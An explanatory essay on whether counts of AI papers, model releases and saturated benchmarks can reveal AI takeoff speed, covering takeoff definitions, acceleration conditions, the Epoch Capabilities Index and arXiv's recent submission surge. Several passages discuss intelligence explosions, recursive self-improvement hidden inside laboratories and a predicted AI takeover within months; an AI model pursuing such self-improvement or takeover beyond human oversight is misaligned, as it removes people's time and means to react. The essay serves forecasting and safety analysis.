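# Can counts of AI papers, model releases and saturated benchmarks show how fast AI takeoff is?

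## What takeoff speed means and what a count would have to show

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it or, in a second usage, from AI with a modest effect on the world to AI with a very large one. Takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. Nobody can time a takeoff that has not finished, so people look for early signs in things they can count. They most often cite the numbers of AI research papers, new models that companies release, and saturated benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and it is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Whether a rise in any of these counts bears on takeoff speed depends on how one measures takeoff speed, which writers have done in several ways.

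### What people mean by takeoff speed

The classic measure of takeoff speed is the time AI takes to get from one level of ability to another. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts considers these bands in line with common usage but notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) similarly finds the two end points, human-level AI and superintelligence, ambiguous, and prefers to measure AI's effect on physical technology. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their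 scientists and engineers.

Takeoff speed can also be defined by economic growth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about twenty years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth on record. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* restates the test as the ratio between one doubling time and the next. Davidson calls ratios of four or more fast and ratios of two or less slow, and finds no ratio as high as two since 1913.

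Davidson also separates takeoff in capabilities from takeoff in impact. Impact takeoff could be slower if regulation holds back existing systems, or faster if adoption speeds up as systems improve. Davidson warns that economic signs "may only appear long after dangerous capabilities are developed". Davidson's main metric for capabilities takeoff is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson concedes that nobody can straightforwardly measure this today, which partly explains the appeal of things that can be counted.

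*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks when AI would speed up its own improvement. Its central term, self-sustaining acceleration, means that AI systems are enough to make AI progress accelerate, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. Full automation of AI research would not guarantee this, because ideas may get harder to find. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the phrase more loosely, for any dramatic AI-driven speed-up that packs years of advances into months or less. Although it treats the danger as urgent, it describes the last few years as "rapid but largely steady progress", so by its own account an explosion would be a break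 with the record so far.

Cotra sorts opinion into three camps. On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a feedback loop and becomes vastly superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries then arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the loop must also include the physical work in the whole chain of production behind AI, and the same transformation takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff. They think automated science will make research modestly faster, or will merely maintain its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated.

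Some people have changed their views on takeoff, or at least their dates. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, long the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress very soon and a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) moved from "the better part of a decade" to superintelligence by 2030, arguing that automated AI research will fit a great deal of progress into one year. Naam (2026) made the sceptic's case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that working researchers also disagree about the risks, the timing and even the possibility.

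The dispute matters because takeoff speed determines how long people have to react. Davidson says a faster takeoff leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, less time to study systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and fewer developers close to the leader. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that self-improving AI would probably speed up capabilities relative to safety research, and that bigger jumps between released models would stop society from learning from the harms of intermediate ones. For Cotra, takeoff speed determines whether a six-month lead in AI gives a lead of six months or of centuries in weapons technology. In September 2026, Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported that AI pioneers and executives had warned that the world is not ready for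 a rapid takeoff.

### Level, rate and acceleration

A count gives a level, which is how much of something there is on a given date. The rate is how fast the level changes, and acceleration is a rise in the rate. For quantities that multiply, the usual rate is percentage growth per year. The invented figures below show three quantities that all start at 100.

| Year | Steady growth | One-off rise in the rate | Self-sustaining acceleration |
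|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 (+100%) | 150 (+50%) | 120 (+20%) |
| 2 | 400 (+100%) | 225 (+50%) | 168 (+40%) |
| 3 | 800 (+100%) | 540 (+140%) | 302 (+80%) |
| 4 | 1,600 (+100%) | 1,296 (+140%) | 786 (+160%) |
| 5 | 3,200 (+100%) | 3,110 (+140%) | 3,302 (+320%) |

By year five all three have grown to between 31 and 33 times their starting level, so their final levels cannot tell them apart. The shape of the curve on an ordinary chart cannot either. The steady column adds 100, 200, 400, 800 and then 1,600 a year, so its curve bends sharply upward even though its growth rate never changes. This is exponential growth, which is not acceleration in the sense that matters here. Large totals can mislead in real cases too. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of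 700 between 2019 and 2026. A constant improvement of about 2.5 times a year would produce that total, but so would many less regular histories.

The other two columns are harder to tell apart, because an observer in year three would see a higher growth rate in both. In the middle column, a single event, such as a new training method or a burst of investment, raised the growth rate, which then held steady. Something like this seems to have happened in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The growth rate keeps rising as the level rises only in the last column.

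Cunningham and colleagues turn this distinction into a condition. Write A for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability. Now raise A by 1%, hold the outside inputs fixed, and see what happens to the flow of new improvements. If the flow rises by less than 1%, the growth rate of A falls as A grows, and progress fizzles. A rise of exactly 1% gives exponential growth, and a rise of more than 1% gives self-sustaining acceleration. A higher A can affect the flow in two ways. Past discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find; call the strength of that effect *s*. Better algorithms also make more capable models (strength *c*), which then contribute to research (strength *r*). The condition is

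*s* + (*c* × *r*) > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *s* alone is well below 1, so AI's own contribution to research would have to make up the difference. With a hypothetical *s* of 0.4, *c* × *r* would have to exceed 0.6.

Any of these strengths can change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", periods in which the condition holds and then lapses. If a piece of low-level software already runs at half its theoretical maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving systems, likewise cautions that gains over a few generations of self-improvement do not imply sustained acceleration. Ord allows for self-improvement that multiplies the speed of progress by a fixed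 factor, or that soon fades. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a definite date. Such a singularity would require the time between one AI system and the successor it helps to build to shrink rapidly towards zero.

### The argument from counts, and the accounting behind it

The strongest argument for using counts is that if AI has begun to do a real share of AI research, laboratories get through more work in a month, which should mean more results to write up, more models fit to release and more benchmarks saturated. The three counts also depend on different people, since academics write most papers, companies release models, and outside groups build many of the benchmarks, so a change in one group's habits is unlikely to raise all three. And it would be odd if research sped up severalfold without affecting any of its output.

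Theory offers some support. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, argue that one can treat the creation of scientific ideas as the number of scientists multiplied by a constant discovery rate. Davidson (2024), in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, gives the basic intuition that more input to research produces more output. Economists mostly reply that something other than thinking will run short, such as computing power for experiments. In the most extreme version of this reply that Davidson reports, no amount of extra thinking could do more than double or triple the pace of research.

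But the argument needs output to mean progress, and a count of papers measures only part of what that requires. Two identities set out the rest:

papers per year = researchers × papers per researcher

total contribution per year = papers per year × average contribution per paper

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add (exactly for continuous compounding, closely for small yearly changes). If the number of researchers grows by 12% in a year, papers per researcher grow by 4%, and the average contribution per paper falls by 9%, the total contribution grows by about 7%, while the paper count grows by 16%. If the number of papers doubles while the average contribution halves, the total contribution stays the same, so progress has not sped up.

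The meaning of a growing paper count depends on the unit used to measure each paper's contribution. Suppose the unit is a proportional improvement, such as the percentage by which a paper cuts the cost of training. The total contribution per year is then the rate of progress, and any lasting rise in it is acceleration. A steadily growing number of papers would therefore mean accelerating progress, provided the average paper went on contributing as much as before. History gives little reason to expect that. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from older industries that where *s* is below 1, steady growth in a technology takes ever more research effort. The number of papers therefore normally grows even when progress is steady.

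In an example from Davidson's talk, one AI researcher writes three papers in three months. Together they double the efficiency of its own algorithms, so two copies can run on the same hardware. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers the next doubling takes. Davidson gives a case with four papers ("Foom") and a case with eight ("Fizzle"). The middle row adds a case with six.

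| Papers needed for the second doubling | Papers per month, before and after | Months per doubling, before and after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, then 2 | 3, then 2 | speeds up |
| 6 | 1, then 2 | 3, then 3 | holds steady |
| 8 | 1, then 2 | 3, then 4 | slows down |

The paper count doubles in every row, so no one could tell an incipient explosion from a slowdown by the count alone. The difference is in how much each paper achieves. Davidson could offer only one rough clue to the real value. In research on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, the second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice as much effort as the first. That falls just on the accelerating side, but the data are very noisy.

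Douglas and Verstyuk find that AI papers and patents have grown by about 7% a year, doubling roughly every ten years, while their measures built from benchmark results double every two and a half to three years. Both sets grew exponentially at roughly constant rates over long periods, though the benchmark measures and patents have grown faster recently. Because the growth rates differ three- or fourfold, these indicators cannot all be tracking the same underlying quantity. In the last decade, paper counts mostly fell short of what Douglas and Verstyuk's model predicts from the supply of computers and researchers, while benchmark performance tended to exceed the model's predictions.

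Hiring alone can greatly increase the first term of the identity. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A company that doubles its staff could double its papers or releases without anyone, with or without an AI assistant, getting results faster. Counts of model releases need the same caution, because total advance equals the number of releases times the average advance per release.

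### How much a surge should change one's mind

An observation can fit a hypothesis very well and still be weak evidence for it. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is accelerating. Suppose also that a surge in papers is 90% likely if it is and 80% likely if it isn't, because money and students are pouring into the field in either case. Out of 100 possible worlds, 20 have acceleration, and 18 of those have a surge. Of the other 80, 64 have one. Acceleration is therefore present in 18 of the 82 worlds with a surge, so seeing a surge raises the person's belief from 20% to about 22%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125. If a surge were only 10% likely without acceleration, the ratio would be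 9, and the same surge would raise the belief to 69%.

Most disputes over counts are therefore about the second probability, that a field would publish more even if it were not accelerating. People readily agree that an accelerating field would publish more, but enthusiasts seldom state how likely the same growth would be without acceleration. That is an empirical question, and the records of other sciences offer some evidence.

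Adding more indicators helps less than it seems to. If three surges were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.125, together they would raise the belief from 20% to about 26%. But rising investment pays for researchers, model training and evaluation all at once, so after one surge appears, the other two are likely to follow whatever is happening to the rate of progress. This makes their combined ratio smaller than it would be if they were independent.

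With the same figures, the absence of a surge would be stronger evidence than a surge. Counts stay flat in 2 of the 20 worlds where AI progress is accelerating and in 16 of the other 80, so a flat count would lower the probability of acceleration from 20% to 11%. That inference is weaker if acceleration could happen out of public view. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* says that the most important question is probably how much AI speeds up AI research, and doubts that anyone outside the leading laboratories will be able to see the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scenario of fast progress inside laboratories and slow diffusion outside, which some find particularly worrying for the same reason.

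The same test applies to better instruments, such as the statistical check for acceleration from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The check raised a false alarm in 38% of simulated histories on average, so its likelihood ratio is below about 2.7 even if it never misses a real acceleration. But unlike the three counts, it is at least based on an estimate of capability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

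That estimate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It exists because a single benchmark can't usefully compare models released years apart. Models from five years ago all score near zero on a test hard enough for today's models, which would all score near 100% on a test suited to the older ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, that a quick succession of saturated benchmarks may mislead, since nobody knows in advance how hard the tests are relative to one another or how wide a range of ability each covers.

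Their remedy adapts item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Suppose one student scores 70% on an easy exam and another scores 55% on a hard one. If enough other students took both exams, their results show how much harder the second is, so the first two students can be placed on a common scale. The method uses these overlaps to estimate the students' abilities and the exams' difficulty together. For the ECI, the test-takers are AI models and the tests are whole benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

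Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores change with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If capability rose by a steady ten points a year, that climb would take three and a half years on WeirdML and sixteen months on ARC-AGI.

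ECI scores have no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and it includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall in the informative middle range. Because the unit is arbitrary, a yearly gain means little in isolation. But in theory ten points mean the same improvement anywhere on the scale, and Epoch AI treats a change in the yearly gain as a sign of faster or slower progress, which is the comparison that a test for acceleration needs. When the index came out, a gain of about five points went with a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A straight line on the ECI thus corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, and neither counts as acceleration.

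The index has weaknesses. It reduces ability to one number, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers can tune models to well-known tests. The even spacing of the scale also depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow S-shaped curves that differ only in position and steepness. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original paper and supplied two of its authors, though Epoch AI owns and runs the index independently.

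Cunningham and colleagues have used the ECI to estimate how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each additional ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by around 9% since coding agents appeared. They call this a rough calculation on very uncertain data and add that the effect has been growing.

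## Counts of AI papers

The number of AI papers can change while the pace of research stays the same, because several people make decisions about a paper before it is counted, and their habits can change. Paper counts still seem closer to research itself than the other two counts, since researchers normally write a paper when they finish a project.

### How a paper enters the count

Researchers or their employers first decide whether to publish their work. If they do, they usually post the paper on arXiv, a free online repository for preprints (papers shared before peer review). Many also submit it to a large annual conference, above all NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, because these matter more in AI than journals do. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) reports that ICLR received 7,243 submissions for its 2024 meeting. Adding up the conferences'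 submission totals would count some papers several times, because researchers often submit a rejected paper to the next conference.

Authors also choose a paper's primary category on arXiv and can list it in others. One category, cs.AI, is named after the field, but much of what people call AI research is listed under machine learning, language or computer vision. Totals of "AI papers" for the same year can therefore be very different depending on which categories someone counts, and a category can grow because authors relabel the kind of work they were already doing.

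Volunteer moderators then decide whether arXiv posts the paper. arXiv's headline totals count all submissions received, including those that moderators reject. CERN Courier (2026) reports that rejection rates have climbed and that the number of submissions held for review has climbed even faster. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, asked for data on all submissions, including those that moderators stop, but did not get it. Rising rejection rates can make submission totals overstate the growth in posted papers, but the effect is limited. If submissions doubled while the share rejected rose from 5% to 15% (invented figures), the number of posted papers would still rise by 79%.

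Counts can also be wrong because of how papers are dated. Woit, in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, noticed an apparent jump in theoretical high-energy physics, from 780 papers in December 2024 to 1,192 in December 2025, but the search dated each paper by its latest revision. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, had an AI agent repeat the search with the original dates, and Woit then found a rise of only about 13%. Chang explained that each revision moves a paper from its old month to a recent one. Counting this way makes any archive seem to accelerate just before the day of the count. Dating papers by their arXiv identifiers can cause a smaller error, because identifiers follow the month arXiv announces a paper, which may not be the month the author submitted it (arXiv help page, *Availability of submissions*).

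### Preprints per hour

Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, treated the paper count as a direct measure of speed. They gathered about 117,000 preprints posted in eight arXiv categories between 1993 and 2019 and defined "innovation speed" as the number of new preprints per hour. They got 3.817 an hour for 2019, more than 148 times their figure for 1994.

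To calculate this they measured the gap between each preprint and the next, to the second, and averaged the gaps over a year. But when one adds up consecutive gaps, every date except the first and the last cancels out. With *M* preprints at times *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on,

(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + (*x*₃ − *x*₂) + … + (*x*ₘ − *x*ₘ₋₁) = *x*ₘ − *x*₁, where *m* = *M*.

The average gap is therefore roughly the length of the year divided by the number of preprints. Dividing the 33,396 preprints in 2019 by the 8,760 hours in the year gives 3.81 preprints an hour. Innovation speed is the annual paper count in other units, and the precise timestamps add no information.

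The multiple of 148 also rests on a small and uncertain starting number. Tang and colleagues give a gap of 39 hours between preprints for 1994, which implies about 220 preprints that year. Elsewhere they put the yearly total at around 100 for the 1990s and at fewer than 30 roughly 25 years earlier.

Their figures suggest that an influx of people drove the growth. In 2019, 46,097 new authors entered the field, about 175 times the rate of the 1990s. Since the inflow of people grew at least as fast as the number of papers, the growth does not imply that anyone was working faster. Posting on arXiv was also becoming normal. A 148-fold rise over 25 years is about 22% a year, three times the 7% that Douglas and Verstyuk found for AI papers and patents. Different definitions of the field may explain some of that gap, but some presumably comes from researchers who had always written papers and only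 later began to post them on arXiv.

Tang and colleagues also found that papers from 2000–2007 waited around a year and a half for their first citation, while papers from 2019 waited only about 0.2 years. These averages are not directly comparable, although the measure looks like better evidence because it concerns how quickly researchers take up each other's results. Tang and colleagues downloaded the preprints in February 2020, and a 2019 paper counted only if it had already been cited by then. The 2019 average therefore leaves out papers that took longer to be cited, which the average for the older papers includes.

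Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one archive, missed much of the talent inside companies because they counted only people who write papers, and did not analyse what caused the speed-up. They also advise AI authors to pay more attention to the quality of their papers than to speed.

### The surge since 2024

arXiv's recent totals are more striking than anything Tang and colleagues had to work with. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, gave the number of submissions for three Septembers, covering all subjects. The growth rates follow from them.

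| September | Submissions | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 9.6% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 40.1% |

Submissions double in about seven and a half years at the first rate and in two years at the second. The growth rate itself rose fourfold, which is acceleration in the strict sense, but this shows acceleration only in the number of submissions.

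Growth has been fastest in cs.AI. Avasthi (2026), a supporter of preprints who opposes arXiv's new limits, writes that submissions there grew more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026, or about 145% a year. Gault (2026), a journalist, mistakenly attributes the sixfold rise to computer science as a whole. Unless other subjects shrank, the totals allow such a rise only if computer science made up less than a fifth of submissions in September 2024, or under 4,000. But Elazar and Antoniak estimate about 153,000 computer science papers for 2025, or nearly 13,000 a month.

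Avasthi adds that other categories doubled, but they must have grown slightly less than that on average, because the overall total, including cs.AI, did not quite double. Growth was also uneven, as Woit's 13% for theoretical high-energy physics shows. Still, the large rise outside AI is informative, because faster AI research would not by itself cause chemists or economists to write more papers, whereas a cheap assistant for writing and coding would help researchers in almost every field.

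arXiv's explanation is similar. Boboris writes that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast a person could produce papers, and the limit is now "up for debate". The September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault reports that, according to arXiv's statement, the problem papers include thin papers of narrow scope, dense papers written by AI, and "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several articles.

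arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions, each of which affects what the count includes:

- From 31 October 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review.
- In January 2026 it began to require that an established author endorse each newcomer. An academic email address had been enough before.
- In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. CERN Courier reports that arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspects and also accepts complaints from readers.
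- On 1 October 2026 it limited every submitter to two submissions per calendar month and three active ones at a time.

The cap had no visible effect on the total in its first month. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. That is 4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. One reason may be that, as Avasthi points out, the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a team of four can still submit eight papers a month by taking turns. Rejected papers also count towards the cap, which should discourage speculative submissions, but one month is too little to judge by. If the total falls later, the fall will reflect the rule at least as much as the pace of research.

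### Brand's search for an acceleration

Total submissions cannot show whether each researcher is getting more done. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) investigated this, and whether papers themselves had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A study of software had found that AI raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but the number of finished releases far less, and Brand wondered if science might show the same pattern. Brand used the records of essentially all arXiv papers over about twenty years, the titles and abstracts of around 380,000 papers from 2015 to 2025, and the full text of around 70,000 papers, drawn at random by category and year from mathematics, computer science, economics, finance and the natural sciences.

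The evidence for a general acceleration was weak. The number of papers in cs.AI, a major outlier among large categories, had more than quadrupled in recent years. In other categories, publication had sped up a little on average, and Brand judged that even this small speedup was recent and fairly concentrated.

Brand then looked at papers per active author, counting anyone with at least one paper in the year as active. This average had grown smoothly for years, without a jump after 2022. Because it mixes newcomers with veterans, Brand also followed the authors who had posted on arXiv before 2020. Their output rose steeply when each author got full credit for every paper. It was lower and fairly flat with fractional counting, which divides the credit for a paper among its authors.

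If four researchers each write one paper alone, each has one paper under both full and fractional counting. If they instead put all four names on all four papers, each has four papers under full counting and still one under fractional counting, though the group has produced no more than before. Brand concluded that output per author has risen mostly because teams have grown. New authors, whom one might expect to be the most eager users of AI, showed no real change under either method.

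Papers did not appear to contain more results, either. The numbers of figures and tables per paper did not clearly rise. In mathematical fields, the average number of theorems and other formal results stayed flat, both per paper and per 10,000 words. More papers linked to a repository of code or data, but that trend did not visibly change after 2022. These measures are crude, as Brand says, because several figures may present one finding. They are also evidence against the opposite worry, that researchers were splitting their work into ever smaller papers, because that should have reduced the number of results per paper, which had not fallen up to 2025.

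To measure originality, Brand converted titles and abstracts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. For each abstract, Brand found the 25 nearest abstracts from the previous month and measured the distance to their centre. That distance has been shrinking for years, so by this measure abstracts have grown more alike. In cs.CL, the category for language research, it dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared. Brand attributes this to researchers turning to the same subject, language models, which more than 40% of the sampled computer science papers now mention. The long decline surprised Brand, but the growing number of papers may partly explain it. When more papers appear each month, the nearest 25 tend to be closer even if the field is as varied as before.

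Brand also tested whether mathematicians were using AI to check their proofs. He had AI agents extract theorems with their proofs, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 look for errors in 4,800 of them, with GPT-5.5 giving a second opinion on a random subset. If mathematicians were routinely checking proofs with AI before posting them, the errors that an AI can catch should have become rarer. Instead, they were, if anything, more common in 2025 than before, and they included algebra slips that seem easy to fix. Brand did not check the errors by hand, so the exact rates are doubtful, but the lack of improvement suggests that many mathematicians were not yet using AI in this way.

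Brand's findings and arXiv's 2026 totals are easier to reconcile than they look because they mostly cover different periods. Brand's yearly trends run to 2025, whereas arXiv's record months came in the autumn of 2026, and a rise that began late in 2025 would hardly show in an annual figure. Brand also counted papers that arXiv had posted, while the totals for September and October 2026 include those that moderators rejected. In both sources, growth is fastest in cs.AI. The 2026 totals cannot show whether fractional output per author has risen too. If it has, researchers may have begun to work faster since Brand's data end. Otherwise, the surge comes from more authors, including people who had never posted before.

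Brand's analysis is also limited as evidence about takeoff speed because its figures for output per author pool every field on arXiv, so a speed-up in AI research alone might not show in the average. Brand doubts that private laboratories have had most of the gains so far, and prefers other explanations: people have limited attention for checking what an AI produces, physical experiments take time, and heavy use of the best models costs too much for most academics.

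### Papers that AI helps to write

Several groups have tried to estimate how many papers AI has written or helped to write. To check whether arXiv was right in 2025 to single out review papers, Elazar and Antoniak ran two detectors on titles and abstracts. Alpha estimates the share of AI text in a whole collection from the adjectives in it, while Pangram, a commercial product, classifies papers one at a time. The table gives the share of computer science papers that each detector attributed to language models.

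| Detector | Reviews, 2023 | Reviews, 2025 | Other papers, 2023 | Other papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, corrected | 12.9% | 28.2% | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Reviews had the higher share, but there are far fewer of them. For 2025 Elazar and Antoniak estimate 4,783 AI-generated reviews against 26,801 other papers, so a ban on reviews leaves most of the AI-generated papers where they were. (The second number may be low: 23.3% of the 141,000 non-review papers they count would be nearly 33,000.)

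Earlier tests put the detectors' error rates below 2.4% for Alpha and below 1% for Pangram. Elazar and Antoniak ran their own check on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, which were almost certainly written by people. Pangram flagged none of them. Alpha flagged 13.1% of the reviews and 1.9% of the rest, so Elazar and Antoniak corrected its results. Nobody can run the same check on recent papers, because nobody knows whether a person or an AI wrote them.

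A bigger problem is that a flag does not show how much of a paper AI wrote. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged only 57.9% of them. Many authors evidently use AI for the abstract and write much of the rest themselves. The detectors also cannot distinguish a paper that an AI wrote from one whose author used AI to polish the English. Most flagged papers might have existed anyway, so their number is a poor guide to how many papers AI has added.

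The concern about reviews goes back at least to *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025), which likens the surge of AI-generated surveys to a cyberattack that overwhelms a server with requests. It charts the average AI-detection scores of computer science surveys over five years and warns that redundant surveys with invented citations will make the good ones hard to find. Surveys can be useful, but they summarise existing results, so a rise in their number increases the paper count without adding new research.

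The share of papers written by AI seems to have kept rising in 2026. NeuronFeed, a news site, summarises an analysis of 12,750 papers up to July 2026 that flagged 65% of recent computer science papers as AI-written, with a false-positive rate of 0.4% on papers from before ChatGPT. The 65% figure may be unreliable, because this account is second-hand and the same detector flagged only 0.7% of mathematics papers, perhaps because it works poorly on equations.

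Kusumegi and colleagues studied whether AI makes authors more productive, using 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences). They treated an author as having adopted language models from the first month in which a detector of AI-written text flagged one of the author's abstracts, and compared adopters with similar authors who had no flagged papers. After adoption, output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The estimated gains were largest, up to 89.3%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, which would make sense if AI mainly saves people the work of writing in a second language.

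Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption produces an apparent rise even when there is no real one. If a detector flags each paper with probability *p*, the chance of at least one flag in a month with *n* papers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 20%, that chance is 20% with one paper and 67% with five. Adoption therefore tends to be dated to an unusually productive month. The month before adoption has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be unusually unproductive.

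Suppose an author averages μ papers a month, with random (Poisson) variation, and never speeds up. If each paper has a probability *p* of being flagged, months without a flagged paper contain μ(1 − *p*) papers on average, and the months after the first flag contain μ. The author's output therefore appears to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), which is a 25% rise when *p* is 20%.

Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv part of the study, then replaced the detector with triggers unrelated to AI use. The percentages below are approximate rises in output, calculated from their average coefficients.

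| What marked an author as an "adopter" | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| A detector of AI text, as in the original study | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in an abstract | 45% |
| A random flag | 35% |
| The same detector on papers from before ChatGPT | 12% |

Using the word "data" does not make anyone more productive, so the 36.2% is very weak evidence that AI does. Renault and colleagues do not deny that AI might raise productivity. Kusumegi and colleagues had warned that they had not established cause and that adoption dates might depend on output. They also excluded the core AI categories to keep the boom in AI research from distorting the result, so even a sound estimate would have applied only to other sciences.

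Kusumegi and colleagues' finding about quality does not depend on adoption dates. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 ICLR submissions, all machine learning papers, followed the same pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that polished writing can now hide weak research. This makes it harder to tell how much a growing number of papers contributes, though it does not prove that the average paper has got worse. Journals face the same difficulty. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) mentions that submissions to one journal have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch while the writing has deteriorated.

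### Does the surge itself show a capability?

One reply is that if AI is the reason people can write so many more papers, the surge is evidence of powerful AI, whatever one thinks of the papers. Avasthi goes further and argues that science itself now moves faster, because a researcher with AI tools and automated analyses running overnight can get from a question to a result, and on to the next question, "in days instead of months". On this view, the paper count is rising because more science is getting done, and arXiv's cap will only hide the increase.

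The first half of the reply is right. No software in 2019 could have helped so many people produce passable technical papers, and today's models can draft text, write code, analyse data and search the literature. For example, Brand found that AI made the study of arXiv much easier and faster, and Chang's agent confirmed Woit's numbers in a few minutes. Small analyses that would once have taken days of tedious work now take little effort, and some of the extra papers surely contain useful ones.

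How much that speeds up research depends on which part of the work AI takes over. If a paper takes twenty weeks, five of them for writing, and AI cuts the writing to one week, the researcher finishes a paper every sixteen weeks and gets 25% more done. Even if writing took no time, the gain would be only 33%. To double the number of equally good papers, AI would have to save ten weeks, which means doing much of the research as well. So if only the writing had become faster, a doubling of submissions would require more authors or thinner papers. Avasthi's account requires savings in the research itself, which Brand could not find in data up to 2025. They may have come since, because AI agents have improved a great deal.

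Even then, the savings would have to be in the right kind of research. The speed of a takeoff depends on how quickly people and AI systems find ways to make AI more capable. That work requires large experiments, the computing power to run them, and judgment about which ideas are worth testing. A competent paper can compare five chatbots on a new set of questions without helping to make the next model any better. An AI that makes such papers easy to produce will greatly increase the count in cs.AI, especially because the subject is fashionable and needs no laboratory.

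Making papers easier to produce would also tend to cause a one-off rise in output. Once most researchers use AI for the parts of the job it does well, the number of papers settles at a higher level or returns to its old growth rate, unless the tools keep improving. Two years of paper counts cannot distinguish this one-off rise from self-sustaining acceleration. Faster AI research, however, should make the capability of new models rise more steeply, and an index such as the ECI could show that over the same two years.

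## How paper counts grew in other fields: inflation, splitting and dilution

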